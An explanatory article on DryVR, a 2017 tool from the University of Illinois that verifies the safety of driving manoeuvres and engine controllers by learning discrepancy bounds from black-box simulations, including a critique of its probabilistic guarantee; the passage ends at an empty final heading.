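# Sayan Mitra and DryVR: verifying partly unknown systems from simulation data

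## Verification from simulations before 2017

DryVR is a method and software tool for checking whether a computer-controlled machine can reach a dangerous state. It handles systems, mostly cars and engines, whose physical behaviour engineers can simulate but cannot write down as equations. Chuchu Fan, Bolun Qi, Sayan Mitra and Mahesh Viswanathan, all at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, presented it in 2017. Mitra, then an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering with a PhD from MIT, works on formal methods (using mathematical proof to check designs) and on control systems for cars, robots and medical devices. Fan was a doctoral student in his department, Qi was a master's student in computer science, and Viswanathan was a computer scientist who had worked with Mitra on the same problem since at least 2013.

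Most of the machinery inside DryVR is older than the tool. It comes from a line of work on turning simulations into proofs.

### Two cars in one lane

Two cars are driving in the same highway lane at the same speed when the front car brakes suddenly. The rear car starts to brake a moment later, once its driver or automatic braking system has reacted. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (Fan, Qi and Mitra, 2017) uses a scenario like this as its running example, which includes nearly every concept the method needs.

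Each car has two modes, cruising and braking. A mode is a way of operating with its own continuous dynamics. A cruising car keeps a constant speed, while a braking car slows down along some deceleration profile. The system's state is a list of numbers, here the positions and velocities of both cars. A system is hybrid if its state changes continuously within each mode and it also switches between modes.

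The initial state is uncertain because the gap between the cars might be anything from 40 to 50 metres, so the analysis begins from a starting set of possible states. The reaction time is uncertain too, so the switch from cruising to braking can happen at any moment in some interval. The unsafe set contains the states that must never occur, here those with less than 2 metres between the cars.

A trajectory is the curve of the system's exact states over time from one starting state. A reachtube is a set, indexed by time, that contains every state the system can reach from the starting set. If a reachtube covering the next T seconds never touches the unsafe set, no collision can happen in those T seconds. A tube that is larger than necessary can still prove this, but one that is much too large will overlap the unsafe set even when no real trajectory goes there, so it cannot show whether the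 system is safe.

A simulation that ends in a collision shows that a design has a flaw, but even thousands of runs without a collision do not prove that it is safe. If the simulator tests gaps of 43.1 and 43.2 metres, infinitely many gaps between them remain untested, and each run records the state only at sampled instants. Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan (2013), in *Verification of Annotated Models from Executions*, write that simulations provide "almost no formal guarantees". Duggirala, Mitra and colleagues, in *C2E2*, compare finding design flaws this way to searching for a needle in a haystack. Tools such as S-TaLiRo and Breach steer simulations towards violations, but Duggirala, Fan and colleagues, in *Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge*, point out that these tools cannot show that no violating run exists, only that one does.

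Classical verification tools instead compute how a whole set of states evolves under the equations of motion. Ariadne represents the set with geometric descriptions, and Flow* uses polynomial approximations with an error margin. Both need the equation dx/dt = f(x) written out, because every step of the calculation uses f.

### From simulations to a proof

Engineers trust simulations because nearby starting states usually lead to nearby outcomes, but a proof requires a bound on how far apart those outcomes can be. Several groups had worked on this problem since 2000. Antoine Girard's 2006 method gave firm guarantees only for linear systems. Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler's 2007 sensitivity analysis estimated how strongly a trajectory responds to a change in its starting state, but for nonlinear systems the estimate can be too high or too low. Duggirala and colleagues instead required a guaranteed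 upper bound, which they called a discrepancy function.

Write ξ(x, t) for the state that the system reaches at time t from the starting state x. In the form that the later papers use, a discrepancy function is a uniformly continuous function β that takes two starting states and a time, returns a non-negative number, and satisfies two conditions:

- (a) ‖ξ(x, t) − ξ(x′, t)‖ ≤ β(x, x′, t) for every pair of starting states x, x′ and every time t > 0;
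- (b) for every t, β(x, x′, t) → 0 as x → x′.

Condition (a) makes β an upper bound on the distance between two trajectories. Condition (b) makes the bound vanish as the starting states converge. Neither condition requires the trajectories themselves to come together over time. They may drift apart for as long as the analysis runs, provided that a close enough start keeps the drift small. (The 2013 definition is somewhat more general, since it lets the user measure distance with a function other than the ordinary one.)

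Given β, a starting set, an unsafe set and a time limit T, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Cover the starting set with finitely many balls of radius δ.
2. Simulate from the centre of each ball up to time T. The result is a simulation trace, a list of sampled states.
3. Widen the trace. Around each sampled state, add a margin equal to the largest value that β takes for any start in the ball, at any time up to the next sample. The widened trace is a reachtube for the whole ball.
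4. Compare the reachtube with the unsafe set. If they do not meet, discard the ball as safe. If some segment of the simulation itself lies wholly inside the unsafe set, stop and return "unsafe", with that simulation as the counterexample.
5. If neither holds, replace the ball with smaller ones, typically of half the radius, and repeat. When no balls remain, return "safe".

Suppose that in the braking example the cars never get closer than 6 metres in the simulation from the centre of a ball, and that β gives a margin of 5 metres. The reachtube then extends down to a gap of 1 metre, which is inside the unsafe set, so the comparison doesn't show whether the ball is safe. The next step, called refinement, is to split the ball in two. If β is proportional to the initial distance, the margin halves to 2.5 metres. If the cars come no closer than 5 and 7 metres in the simulations from the two new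 centres, the tubes stop at 2.5 and 4.5 metres, and both halves are safe.

Numerical simulators make rounding and integration errors, so the 2013 implementation used a validated solver, which returns small regions certain to contain the true state, rather than single points. The algorithm also has to handle switches between modes. If the rear car may start braking at any time between 0.7 and 2.4 seconds, the algorithm uses the part of the cruising reachtube in that interval as the starting set for braking. Errors accumulate, and when the starting set becomes too coarse for the algorithm to reach a decision, it restarts with smaller balls.

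Duggirala and colleagues proved that this procedure is sound and relatively complete. Soundness means that it never returns a wrong "safe" or "unsafe", and this follows from condition (a), since the reachtube leaves no trajectory out. Relative completeness means that it always finishes with an answer if the system is unsafe or robustly safe. A system is robustly safe if its reachable states, enlarged by some small margin, would still avoid the unsafe set. This guarantee follows from condition (b), since smaller balls give arbitrarily tight tubes, but it does not cover borderline cases. If the cars come to exactly 2 metres and no closer, the system is safe, but every tube of positive width overlaps the unsafe set, so the splitting may go on forever. The 2013 tool stopped without an answer when the pieces shrank to 10⁻⁷.

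Both proofs assume that β is correct. Where it comes from is therefore the main question for the whole approach.

### Why a crude bound fails

One discrepancy function is nearly always to hand. The function f has Lipschitz constant L if ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all states x and y, so that L limits how much the rate of change can differ between two states. A standard inequality then gives

β(x, x′, t) = ‖x − x′‖ e^(Lt).

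This satisfies both conditions, but it is close to useless except over very short times. With L = 2 and T = 5 seconds, e^(LT) = e^10, or about 22,000, so 1 centimetre of initial uncertainty becomes a margin of about 220 metres.

*Data-driven verification*, a set of course slides from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, gives dx/dt = −2x as an example with this constant and labels the bound "bad". The bound is especially poor here because the trajectories converge, and two that start 1 centimetre apart are less than a thousandth of a millimetre apart after 5 seconds. The Lipschitz constant measures how strongly f varies but not the sign of the variation, so it doesn't distinguish systems whose trajectories converge from those whose trajectories diverge.

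Refinement can make up for this in principle. To keep the margin under 1 metre at 5 seconds, each ball needs a radius below 0.05 millimetres, so covering a 10-metre range of one variable takes about 110,000 simulations. Adding a second uncertain variable with the same range raises the number to more than 12 billion.

The 2013 paper has a milder case, an electrical circuit whose oscillations die away. Proving a safety property took 70 simulations with the Lipschitz bound and 10 with either of two tighter bounds from control theory. The property covered only the first 1.2 units of time, by which point the Lipschitz factor had reached about 33. Over longer periods the gap widens exponentially.

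Duggirala and colleagues had the user supply the tighter bound as an annotation on the model, much as a programmer annotates a loop with a property that it preserves. Their tool, C2E2 (Compare-Execute-Check-Engine), carried out the rest of the verification. By 2015 the annotation was a pair of numbers for each mode, K and γ, which gave the bound K‖x − x′‖e^(γt). For a model of a heart cell driven by a pacemaker, Duggirala and colleagues used K = 3.8 and γ = −0.2, so the bound shrinks with time.

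The method was fast when it had good annotations. On a pair of coupled oscillators, a standard test problem with four variables, C2E2 took 1.43 seconds, compared with 91 for Flow* and 271 for Ariadne. The comparison slightly favors C2E2 because its time excludes finding the discrepancy function, which a person did beforehand and which can be the hard part for nonlinear systems.

Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, automated it. Their procedure works through a simulation one short time step at a time. The Lipschitz bound allows little growth within a single step (2 per cent over a hundredth of a second with L = 2), so the procedure uses it to find a rough region that contains all the trajectories during that step. It then examines the Jacobian J over this region. J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and it describes how the rate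 of change responds to small changes in the state. The largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2, limits the rate at which any two trajectories in the region can separate. The procedure computes that eigenvalue at the centre of the region and adds an allowance for how much J varies across it, which gives a rate b for the step. Over a step of length τ, distances grow by a factor of at most e^(bτ), and the procedure multiplies these factors along the simulation.

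The rate b can be negative. For dx/dt = −2x the Jacobian is −2 everywhere, and the procedure returns e^(−2t), which is exactly right.

The method can still give a bound that is much too loose. Fan and Mitra give the example of a linear system that only oscillates, with dx₁/dt = 3x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁. Its trajectories neither converge nor diverge in the long run, but the symmetric part of the Jacobian has an eigenvalue of 1, so the bound grows as e^t, reaching about 148 at 5 seconds. A linear change of coordinates turns the elliptical orbits into circles and removes the growth, leaving only a constant factor of √3. According to the C2E2 version history at the University of Illinois, the tool has computed its bounds on the fly since version 0.3, and users no longer need to annotate their models.

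### Models that nobody can write down

All of this still requires f. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and someone has to have the formula to differentiate.

That requirement limited what C2E2 could verify. In 2015, it verified a car engine model from a Toyota benchmark suite, but only in the version with polynomial equations. Engineers had simplified the fuller models into this version by replacing look-up tables with polynomial fits, delays with simple filters, and a controller that acts at discrete instants with a continuous one. Duggirala and colleagues acknowledged that C2E2 could not handle the delays and look-up tables of the more faithful versions. In *Statistical verification of the Toyota powertrain control verification benchmark*, Roohi, Wang and colleagues (2017) applied a weaker kind of check to the most complicated model in the suite. They simulated its code and concluded,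 with high statistical confidence, that the required properties hold for at least 98% of possible initial operating conditions.

Autonomous cars made the problem urgent for Mitra's group. Fan and colleagues argued in 2017 that existing design and test methods could not give the assurance such cars need, since their control systems are layered, come from long supply chains and increasingly contain machine learning. They cited an estimate that demonstrating an acceptable rate of catastrophic failures for a fleet could take hundreds of billions of miles of driving, when tests by Waymo and Tesla stood at around 100 million. This gap of more than a thousandfold is a good reason not to rely on mileage alone. It supports formal verification less directly, because a proof about a simulated car applies to the road only as far as the simulator is accurate, and they concede in the same article that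 correctness ultimately depends on the underlying model.

In *DRYVR*, Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017) begin by complaining that existing verification approaches assume "nice mathematical models". Real control systems come as a mixture of simulation code, differential equations, block diagrams and hand-tuned look-up tables, and extracting clean equations from these is usually infeasible.

Some parts of a system are untidier than others. In an automatic emergency braking system, the logic that decides when to brake and for how long is fairly clean code that an engineer can read. The vehicle's dynamics have hundreds of parameters and are hard to describe. Fan and colleagues report the same division across the automotive systems they studied. They studied only a handful of examples, but these were ordinary ones, such as lane changes and gear shifts.

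DryVR divides its model into these two parts. The readable part becomes a transition graph, a graph without cycles that shows which mode may follow which, and in what time interval. The rest is a black-box simulator, a program that takes a mode and a starting state and returns the states that follow, without revealing any equations. Covering, simulating, widening and splitting work on this model almost as before, except that DryVR has to learn the discrepancy function from the simulation traces.

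## How DryVR learns a bound from simulations

DryVR assumes a shape for the discrepancy function and uses simulation traces to find the numbers. The shape is the exponential one that C2E2's users once supplied by hand:

β(x, x′, t) = ‖x − x′‖ K e^(γt).

Fan and colleagues call this a global exponential discrepancy because one pair of constants, K and γ, covers the whole period from 0 to T. Whatever the constants are, the bound shrinks to zero as the two starting states converge, so condition (b) holds. Only condition (a) can fail, because it requires the bound to be high enough for every pair of trajectories.

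### Fitting a line above the data

Take two simulation traces in the same mode and write d(t) for the distance between them at time t. The bound holds for this pair if d(t) ≤ d(0) K e^(γt). Dividing by d(0) and taking logarithms gives

ln(d(t)/d(0)) ≤ γt + ln K.

The right-hand side is a straight line in t, with slope γ and intercept ln K. Each pair of traces gives one point at each sampled time on a graph of log ratio against time. A log ratio of 0 means the two trajectories are as far apart as when they started, and 0.69 means the distance has doubled. A bound fits the data if no point lies above its line.

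Finding such a line is a linear program, which means minimising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The two unknowns are γ and ln K, and each point gives one inequality. Twenty traces make 190 pairs, and the traces in the 2017 experiments had between 100 and 10,000 time points each, which gives between 19,000 and 1.9 million inequalities. Only the highest point at each instant matters, so the problem reduces to one inequality per time point. DryVR repeats the fit for every mode, and within a mode for every starting set it reaches as it works through the transition graph.

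A line can be drawn above any finite set of points, but Fan and colleagues assume that some line lies above every point the system could produce. If the hidden equations have a Lipschitz constant L, the line with slope L and intercept 0 does so, and the fit searches for a lower one. There may be no such line if the simulator contains an abrupt switch. Suppose dx/dt is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. Two trajectories that start a millimetre either side of zero are about 2 metres apart after each has travelled 1 metre, and the same is true if they start a micrometre either side. The ratio of their later distance to their initial distance therefore has no upper limit, so no K and γ are valid for all pairs. A fit to 20 traces would still succeed, with no sign that anything was wrong.

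### Choosing among the lines

Many lines lie above the data, but one far above them makes the reachtube too wide to be useful. Suppose the largest log ratios at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The trajectories spread to about 2.2 times their original distance and then move most of the way back.

In their April 2017 overview, Fan and colleagues choose the constants that minimise the area under K e^(γt) between 0 and T. The area is convex, though not linear, so the problem is still easy to solve. In the example, the best line passes through the points at t = 1 and t = 2, which gives γ = −0.3 and K ≈ 3.0.

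In the paper that introduced DryVR, the objective is instead to minimise γT + ln K, which is the height of the line at the final time only. In the example the minimum is 0.1, and every line through the last point with a slope of −0.4 or steeper achieves it. The objective therefore gives the same value for γ = −0.4 with K ≈ 3.7, γ = −1 with K ≈ 22, and γ = −5 with K ≈ 3.6 million. The table shows the distance each bound allows, as a multiple of the initial distance.

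| | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio in the data | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | |
| γ = −0.3, K ≈ 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| γ = −0.4, K ≈ 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| γ = −1, K ≈ 22 | 22.2 | 8.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 21.1 |

With γ = −1, the margin at time 0 is 22 times the radius of the starting ball, before the system has moved at all. Any finite set of points allows the same kind of tie, because a line through the last point lies above all the earlier ones once it slopes downward steeply enough. Choosing a line by γT + ln K therefore always requires a second rule to pick one answer.

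This may do little harm in practice. DryVR solves its linear programs with the GLPK package, whose simplex method stops at a corner of the region of permitted solutions. The only corner among the tied solutions here is γ = −0.4 with K ≈ 3.7, and its area is 8% above the minimum.

### Splitting the time period

A single exponential can only rise throughout the period or fall throughout it, so it fits badly when trajectories spread and then converge. Fan and colleagues also offer a piecewise exponential discrepancy. DryVR cuts the period at times t₁, t₂ and so on, and learns a separate rate γᵢ for each interval. For a time t in interval i, the formula adds up the growth so far:

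β(x, x′, t) = ‖x − x′‖ K e^(γ₁(t₁ − t₀) + … + γᵢ(t − tᵢ₋₁)).

If a single pair of traces produced all four points in the example, K = 1 with rates of 0.8, −0.3 and −0.4 would match them exactly.

DryVR would not choose those intervals, however. Fan and colleagues found that rates of 2 or more, which multiply distances by at least 7.4 per unit of time, gave very wide reachtubes. DryVR therefore makes each interval as long as it can while keeping γᵢ below 2. This rule divides the period when distances grow fast, rather than cutting at the point where trajectories stop spreading and start converging. In the example it makes no cut, because a single rate of 0.8 with K = 1 already satisfies it. The rule also depends on keeping K small, since a large enough K allows a low rate for any data.

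The combined formula can give too small a bound when K is greater than 1, because it includes K only once. Fan and colleagues define the constants so that distances may grow by a factor of K within each interval, on top of the exponential growth. Over three intervals with K = 2, this definition allows an extra factor of 8, but the formula allows only 2. The problem does not arise when K = 1. In their experiments, the piecewise version gave a more precise reachtube for an engine model and made little difference elsewhere. They used the global version for their main results.

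### How often the learned bounds held

Fan and colleagues tested the method on dozens of modes with complex, nonlinear trajectories. For each mode, they drew random starting states independently, ran simulations from them and fitted a bound to these training traces. They then ran 1,000 new simulations and checked the bound for every pair of them at every time point. The 1,000 new traces form 499,500 pairs, so each test involved at least 50 million checks.

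With more than 10 training traces, the bound was correct at 96% of the test points, and with more than 20 it was correct at over 99.9%. DryVR uses 10 training traces by default, according to the *Parameters configuration* page of its user manual, but users can raise this number.

These results are strong for so few simulations, but they measure how often the bound fails at individual time points, while a reachtube has to contain a trajectory at every instant. If each trace has 1,000 time points, a failure rate just under 0.1% could mean that a few pairs of traces fail at many points or that nearly every pair fails at one. Fan and colleagues do not report which, or by how much the failing distances exceeded the bound. Their test is stricter than the tool needs in one respect, because it compared all pairs. A reachtube surrounds the trace from the centre of a ball, so the bound only has to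 hold between that trace and the others.

### The guarantee and its proof

Fan and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee, of a kind known as probably approximately correct, or PAC. Suppose that the points come independently from some probability distribution, which nobody needs to know. Define the error of a line as the probability that a new point from the same distribution lies above it. Their Proposition 3.1 concerns the line that the algorithm fits to k sampled points. If

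k ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the error of that line is less than ε. (Here δ is a probability and not the radius of a ball.) For ε = δ = 0.01, the formula requires 461 points.

To prove this, suppose the algorithm returns a line whose error is greater than ε, meaning that a random point lands above the line with probability greater than ε. The algorithm can have returned this line only if none of the k samples landed above it, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^k. Since 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), this is at most e^(−εk), which is at most δ when k satisfies the formula.

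The mistake is in the step that introduces (1 − ε)^k. That expression is the probability that k samples all miss a set chosen in advance, but B depends on the samples, because the algorithm picks its line to lie above all of them. Infinitely many lines have an error above ε. Each has only a small chance of having no sample above it, but the chance that at least one has none is larger, and the algorithm chooses from the lines with no sample above them.

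The formula would be right if the slope were fixed and the algorithm learned only the lowest possible intercept. The line would then touch the highest sample (measured relative to the slope), and its error would exceed ε only if none of the k samples fell in the top fraction ε of the distribution. Learning the slope as well requires more samples.

Scenario optimisation, the theory of optimisation problems whose constraints come from random samples, provides a bound that allows for this. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, use a standard version. For a convex problem with m unknowns, it is enough to have

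k ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m).

With two unknowns and ε = δ = 0.01, the standard bound requires 1,322 samples, nearly three times the 461 from Proposition 3.1. This comparison overstates the error, because the standard bound requires more samples than necessary. The sharpest general bound for two unknowns limits the failure probability to (1 − ε)^k + kε(1 − ε)^(k−1). By that formula, 662 samples are enough, while 461 give a failure probability of up to 5.5% instead of the promised 1%. The mistake is therefore easy to correct with about 44% more samples, provided the optimisation has a unique solution or a fixed rule for breaking ties. γT + ln K alone provides neither.

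Wu and colleagues warn about the same kind of mistake in other methods for black-box systems, not in DryVR. They point out that a probability bound that holds for each fixed choice does not automatically hold for a choice that depends on the data. They also correct an earlier theorem whose proof used the same samples at two stages.

### Twenty traces are not thousands of samples

The second weakness is far more serious. Proposition 3.1 requires independent points, but DryVR gets its points by pairing a few traces in every possible way. A pair of traces with 10,000 time points provides 10,000 points for the graph but contains information about only two starting states. Pairs that share a trace are not independent of each other either.

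If all the points counted as independent, the theory would seem to agree with the experiments. Twenty traces form 190 pairs, which at 100 time points each give 19,000 points. For δ = 0.05, the formula then gives an ε of about 0.00016, in line with the success rate of over 99.9%.

It is safer to count each pair of traces as one sample, which fails if the bound is too low for that pair at any sampled time. Twenty traces can form only ten pairs with no trace in common. If DryVR fitted its line to those ten pairs alone, even the formula in Proposition 3.1, with k = 10 and δ = 0.05, would give ε ≈ 0.30, which means 95% confidence only that the bound fails for fewer than 30% of pairs. The sharp two-unknown bound raises this figure to 39%, and the standard scenario bound raises it to 99.9%, which guarantees almost nothing. Reaching ε = δ = 0.01 with separate pairs takes 922 traces by the original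 formula and 1,324 by the sharp one.

In the April 2017 overview, Fan and colleagues state the guarantee using the number of starting states instead of the number of points. That is closer to the right count, but the proof still doesn't cover it, because a discrepancy function concerns pairs of states. Even with this count, 20 traces give only ε ≈ 0.15 at δ = 0.05. Proposition 3.1 therefore does not explain the success rate of over 99.9%, which is an experimental finding about the modes they tested.

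### Checking the bound on fresh data

The best reply to both objections is that a user can test DryVR's fitted line on new simulations instead of deriving the guarantee from the training traces. The line is fixed before the user draws the test samples, so the simple argument with (1 − ε)^k is valid, as long as those samples are independent.

Statisticians call this the holdout method. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for reachable sets of any kind. If none of M independent test samples fail, the true failure rate is at most ln(1/δ)/M with confidence 1 − δ. This is the formula of Proposition 3.1 rearranged and applied to test data instead of training data. If some samples fail, the binomial distribution gives a somewhat larger upper bound.

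The 1,000 test traces for each DryVR mode can be split into 500 pairs that share no traces. If the bound held throughout for all 500 pairs, its failure rate would be below 0.6% with 95% confidence. The 20 training traces give a limit of only 30%. Five failures among the 500 pairs would raise the 0.6% limit to about 2%. These limits can't be calculated from the published percentages, which count points across overlapping pairs, but anyone with a simulator could repeat the test and count the failed pairs. Users would have to do this themselves, because the settings listed in DryVR's manual include no such test.

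They could also skip the discrepancy function and test the reachtube directly. Dietrich and colleagues did this for a simple linear system with two variables. They fitted a tube to 1,500 trajectories by another method, then ran 1,500 new ones and counted a trajectory as a failure if it left the tube at any time. Of the new trajectories, 138 failed, or 9.2%, and they concluded that the true failure rate was at most 14.4%, with a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. The test gave a reliable bound on the failure rate even though the tube was poor. A user who then widens the tube has to test it on new trajectories, because the old ones have influenced the design. This takes little time with a fast simulator.

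After a holdout test, a learned bound may still fail in some fraction ε of cases, while the soundness theorem for the whole tool assumes that every learned bound is correct for all trajectories. The bound may also fail by a large margin in those cases. Suppose the starting states fill a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the distance by which a trajectory overshoots the tube changes by at most L for each unit of change in its starting state. Dietrich and colleagues show that overshoots confined to a fraction ε of the ball can still be as large as Lε^(1/d). For ε = 0.01, that is 0.01L with one variable but 0.56L with eight, the number needed to describe two cars with four variables each. With only samples and the constant L to work from, the number of simulations needed to rule out overshoots above a given size grows exponentially with d. With eight variables, halving the permitted overshoot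 multiplies that number by 256.

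## Verifying driving manoeuvres and engine control

A learned bound covers one mode from one starting set, but a car overtaking another goes through six modes in a row. DryVR therefore has to carry a set of states from each mode into the next. The GraphReach procedure does this, and VerifySafety runs GraphReach repeatedly until it can decide whether the system is safe.

### From one mode to the next

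The vertices of the transition graph are modes, and each edge carries a switching interval, counted from entry into the current mode. Because the graph has no cycles, GraphReach can order the vertices so that each one comes after all those that lead to it. It then works through them, as Fan and colleagues describe:

1. Find the latest time at which the system can leave the current mode.
2. Learn a discrepancy function for the mode, from the current starting set up to that time.
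3. Run simulations from the starting set and widen them into a reachtube.
4. For each outgoing edge, cut out the part of the reachtube inside the switching interval. This part becomes a starting set for the next vertex.

If several paths lead to a vertex, it receives several starting sets, and GraphReach repeats steps 2 to 4 for each.

The manual of a later version of DryVR gives a small example. The front car starts between positions 0.5 and 1 on the road and the rear car between −17 and −15, both moving at speed 1. The front car brakes within the first 0.1 seconds, and the rear car brakes 0.8 to 0.9 seconds after that. Leaving aside the margins that the learned bounds add, the rear car is between −17 and −14.9 when the front car brakes, and between −16.2 and −14 when the rear car brakes. The width of its range of positions has grown from 2 to 2.2 only because the switching times are uncertain.

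The effect is much larger at highway speed. At 30 metres per second, a one-second switching interval adds 30 metres to each car's range of positions. The manual's input format defines a starting set by lower and upper limits on each variable. If later starting sets take the same form, they don't record that both cars moved forward together, so two cars that are always 20 metres apart can appear to collide.

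### Safe, unsafe or split again

VerifySafety uses the same loop of checking and splitting as the 2013 algorithm, but runs GraphReach on each piece of the starting set. If some segment of a reachtube lies wholly inside the unsafe set, it returns "unsafe" with that reachtube and the path through the graph that led there. To refine, it can split the piece to narrow the reachtubes, or split the switching intervals to shrink the starting sets of later modes.

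The rule for "unsafe" works because the system may switch at any moment in an interval. As long as the learned bounds are correct, every segment of a reachtube therefore contains at least one state that the system actually reaches. If the whole segment is unsafe, the system reaches an unsafe state.

DryVR first simulates a few random runs of the whole system and returns "unsafe" at once if one of them enters the unsafe set. This result does not depend on a learned bound, because the run itself is a counterexample. The later version can also return "unknown" if it reaches a limit on refinement. By default, the limit is 10 for the original starting set and 2 for later modes, so DryVR may return "unknown" even for a robustly safe system unless the user raises the limits.

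### Overtaking, mode by mode

In the overtaking scenario, car A drives behind car B in the right lane. Four variables describe each car's position and velocity along and across the road. The black box is a vehicle model in Simulink, a commercial simulation program. Each vertex of the transition graph gives a mode for each car.

Car A speeds up, changes to the left lane, speeds up again to pass car B, brakes, changes back to the right lane and cruises. The graph also has branches for what B might do. If B speeds up before A starts accelerating to pass, A gives up and returns to the right lane. If B brakes before A pulls out, A adjusts when it moves left. According to the *Examples* page of DryVR's user manual, A may either complete or abandon the manoeuvre, provided the cars keep a safe distance throughout.

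Fan and colleagues illustrate the analysis with a simpler version in which B only cruises. Both cars start at speed 1, A between positions 0 and 2 and B between 15 and 17. They are too close if less than 2 apart both along the road and across it. DryVR proves this version safe. The reachtubes for position along the road cross because A passes B, but A is in the left lane when they do.

When B starts between 30 and 40 instead, DryVR finds a counterexample, even though a longer gap would normally be safer. A returns to the right lane after the same intervals however far ahead B started, so it can presumably move back before it has passed B.

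### The 2017 results

Fan and colleagues ran the full overtaking scenario and four other systems on a laptop. In the table, the starting ranges for cars are positions along the road, and the times include simulation, learning and all refinements.

| System | Vertices, edges | Starting ranges | Answer | Refinements | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 12, 13 | A −1 to 1, B 14 to 16 | safe | 4 | 208.4 s |
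| Overtaking | 12, 13 | A −1 to 1, B 4 to 6.5 | unsafe | 5 | 152.5 s |
| Merging | 7, 7 | A −5 to 5, B −2 to 2 | safe | 0 | 55.0 s |
| Merging | 7, 7 | A −5 to 5, B 2 to 10 | unsafe | – | 38.7 s |
| Three cars | 6, 5 | A −3 to 3, B 14 to 23, C 36 to 45 | safe | 4 | 197.6 s |
| Three cars | 6, 5 | A −3 to 3, B 14 to 15, C 16 to 20 | unsafe | – | 21.3 s |
| Powertrain | 5, 6 | air-fuel ratio 14.6 to 14.8 | safe | 2 | 217.4 s |
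| Automatic transmission | 4, 3 | engine speed 900 to 1,000 rpm | safe | 2 | 109.2 s |

(For merging, Fan and colleagues print A's range as a position across the road. This is probably a slip, since a range of 10 would be wider than a lane.)

In the merging scenario, A moves from the left lane into B's lane. In the three-car scenario, A overtakes B and has to fit in behind a third car, C. The two dashes probably mean that a random simulation found a collision before VerifySafety started, which would explain why those runs were the fastest. The unsafe three-car case is a weak test because its starting ranges allow B at 15 and C at 16. If the limit is 2, as in the simpler overtaking example, those cars are too close at the start.

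The powertrain is the engine control system from the Toyota suite. Its air-fuel ratio affects fuel economy and emissions. After 4 seconds in normal mode the ratio must stay between 14.6 and 14.8, and after 4 seconds in power mode between 12.4 and 12.6. VerifySafety can check such requirements because they refer only to the time since the last switch. Earlier proofs by the same group used a simplified model of this engine, while the model used here keeps a controller that samples the engine at intervals and holds its output constant between samples.

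A typical requirement for the transmission is that the engine stays below 4,000 rpm as the car shifts from first gear to fourth. Other researchers had used S-TaLiRo to search the transmission model for violations, but Fan and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to prove it safe.

Every run finished in under four minutes, which is fast for systems with no written equations. However, the exact figures are hard to reproduce. The group could not release the Simulink models because of licensing, so it rebuilt the car scenarios in Python. DryVR also picks its simulations at random, so run times and the number of refinements can vary between runs.

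### What a "safe" answer depends on

DryVR's formal guarantee is Theorem 3.2 in the paper by Fan and colleagues. If every bound that DryVR learns is a true discrepancy function for its mode, VerifySafety is sound, so its "safe" and "unsafe" answers are always right.

Fan and colleagues introduce this as a "probabilistic soundness guarantee", but the theorem contains no probabilities. It assumes that the bounds are correct, so the probability that they are wrong has to come from the learning step. Suppose that Proposition 3.1 held as stated, so that each learned bound missed its accuracy target ε with probability at most δ. By the union bound, the probability of at least one miss is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. GraphReach learns at least one bound for each vertex, so the overtaking graph needs at least twelve. With twelve bounds and δ = 0.01, the probability that one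 or more of them misses its target can be as high as 12%.

Refinement adds more calls. If each of the four refinements in the safe overtaking run split one piece in two, DryVR went through the graph nine times and learned at least 108 bounds. The calls' failure probabilities then add up to more than 100%, so there is no overall guarantee. Because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, keeping the total risk at 1% over 108 calls takes about twice as many samples per call, 929 instead of 461 by the formula in Proposition 3.1.

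The theorem requires a bound that never fails, but more samples cannot reduce the failure rate ε to zero. That rate also applies to the states that DryVR samples, and real runs may be distributed differently. For example, if the states that cars reach at the end of a lane change fill only a tenth of the next starting set, a bound that fails for 1% of the whole set could fail for 10% of real runs.

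A user can avoid both the sum and the mismatch by applying the holdout method to whole manoeuvres. The user simulates new runs from start to finish, with starting states and switching times drawn as they would occur in use, and counts the runs that leave the reachtubes at any point. The resulting limit on the failure rate covers the entire manoeuvre.

### One proof for many timings

Fan and colleagues also give two rules for extending a "safe" answer to systems that DryVR has not analysed, one of which concerns timing. In their emergency-braking example, car A approaches a stationary car, and either of two sensor systems can trigger the brakes, one after 1 to 2 seconds and the other after 2.5 to 3.5 seconds. A simpler graph has a single switch to braking at any time from 0.5 to 4.5 seconds. Every run of the real system is also a run of the simpler graph, so if the simpler graph is safe, the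 real system is too. The same proof covers any later change to the sensors that keeps the switch to braking within that window.

For larger graphs, an algorithm can check this by pairing vertices of the narrow graph with vertices of the wide one. Paired vertices must have the same mode, and every initial vertex of the narrow graph must have an initial partner. For each edge leaving a vertex of the narrow graph, that vertex's partner must have edges that together cover the same switching interval and lead to partners of the edge's destination. The algorithm starts with all possible pairs and repeatedly removes those that break a condition until there are none left to remove.

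The pairing test takes polynomial time, but it is only a sufficient condition, so it can miss some cases in which the wide graph covers the narrow one. An exact test of whether one graph allows every timed sequence that another does is also possible, but the worst-case running time of the method that Fan and colleagues cite grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

The rule does not hold in reverse, because DryVR might find the simpler graph unsafe when the real system is safe. The simpler graph allows braking at 4.5 seconds, a second later than the real system ever brakes. At 10 metres per second, that brings the car 10 metres closer to the obstacle.

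### Repeating a manoeuvre without limit

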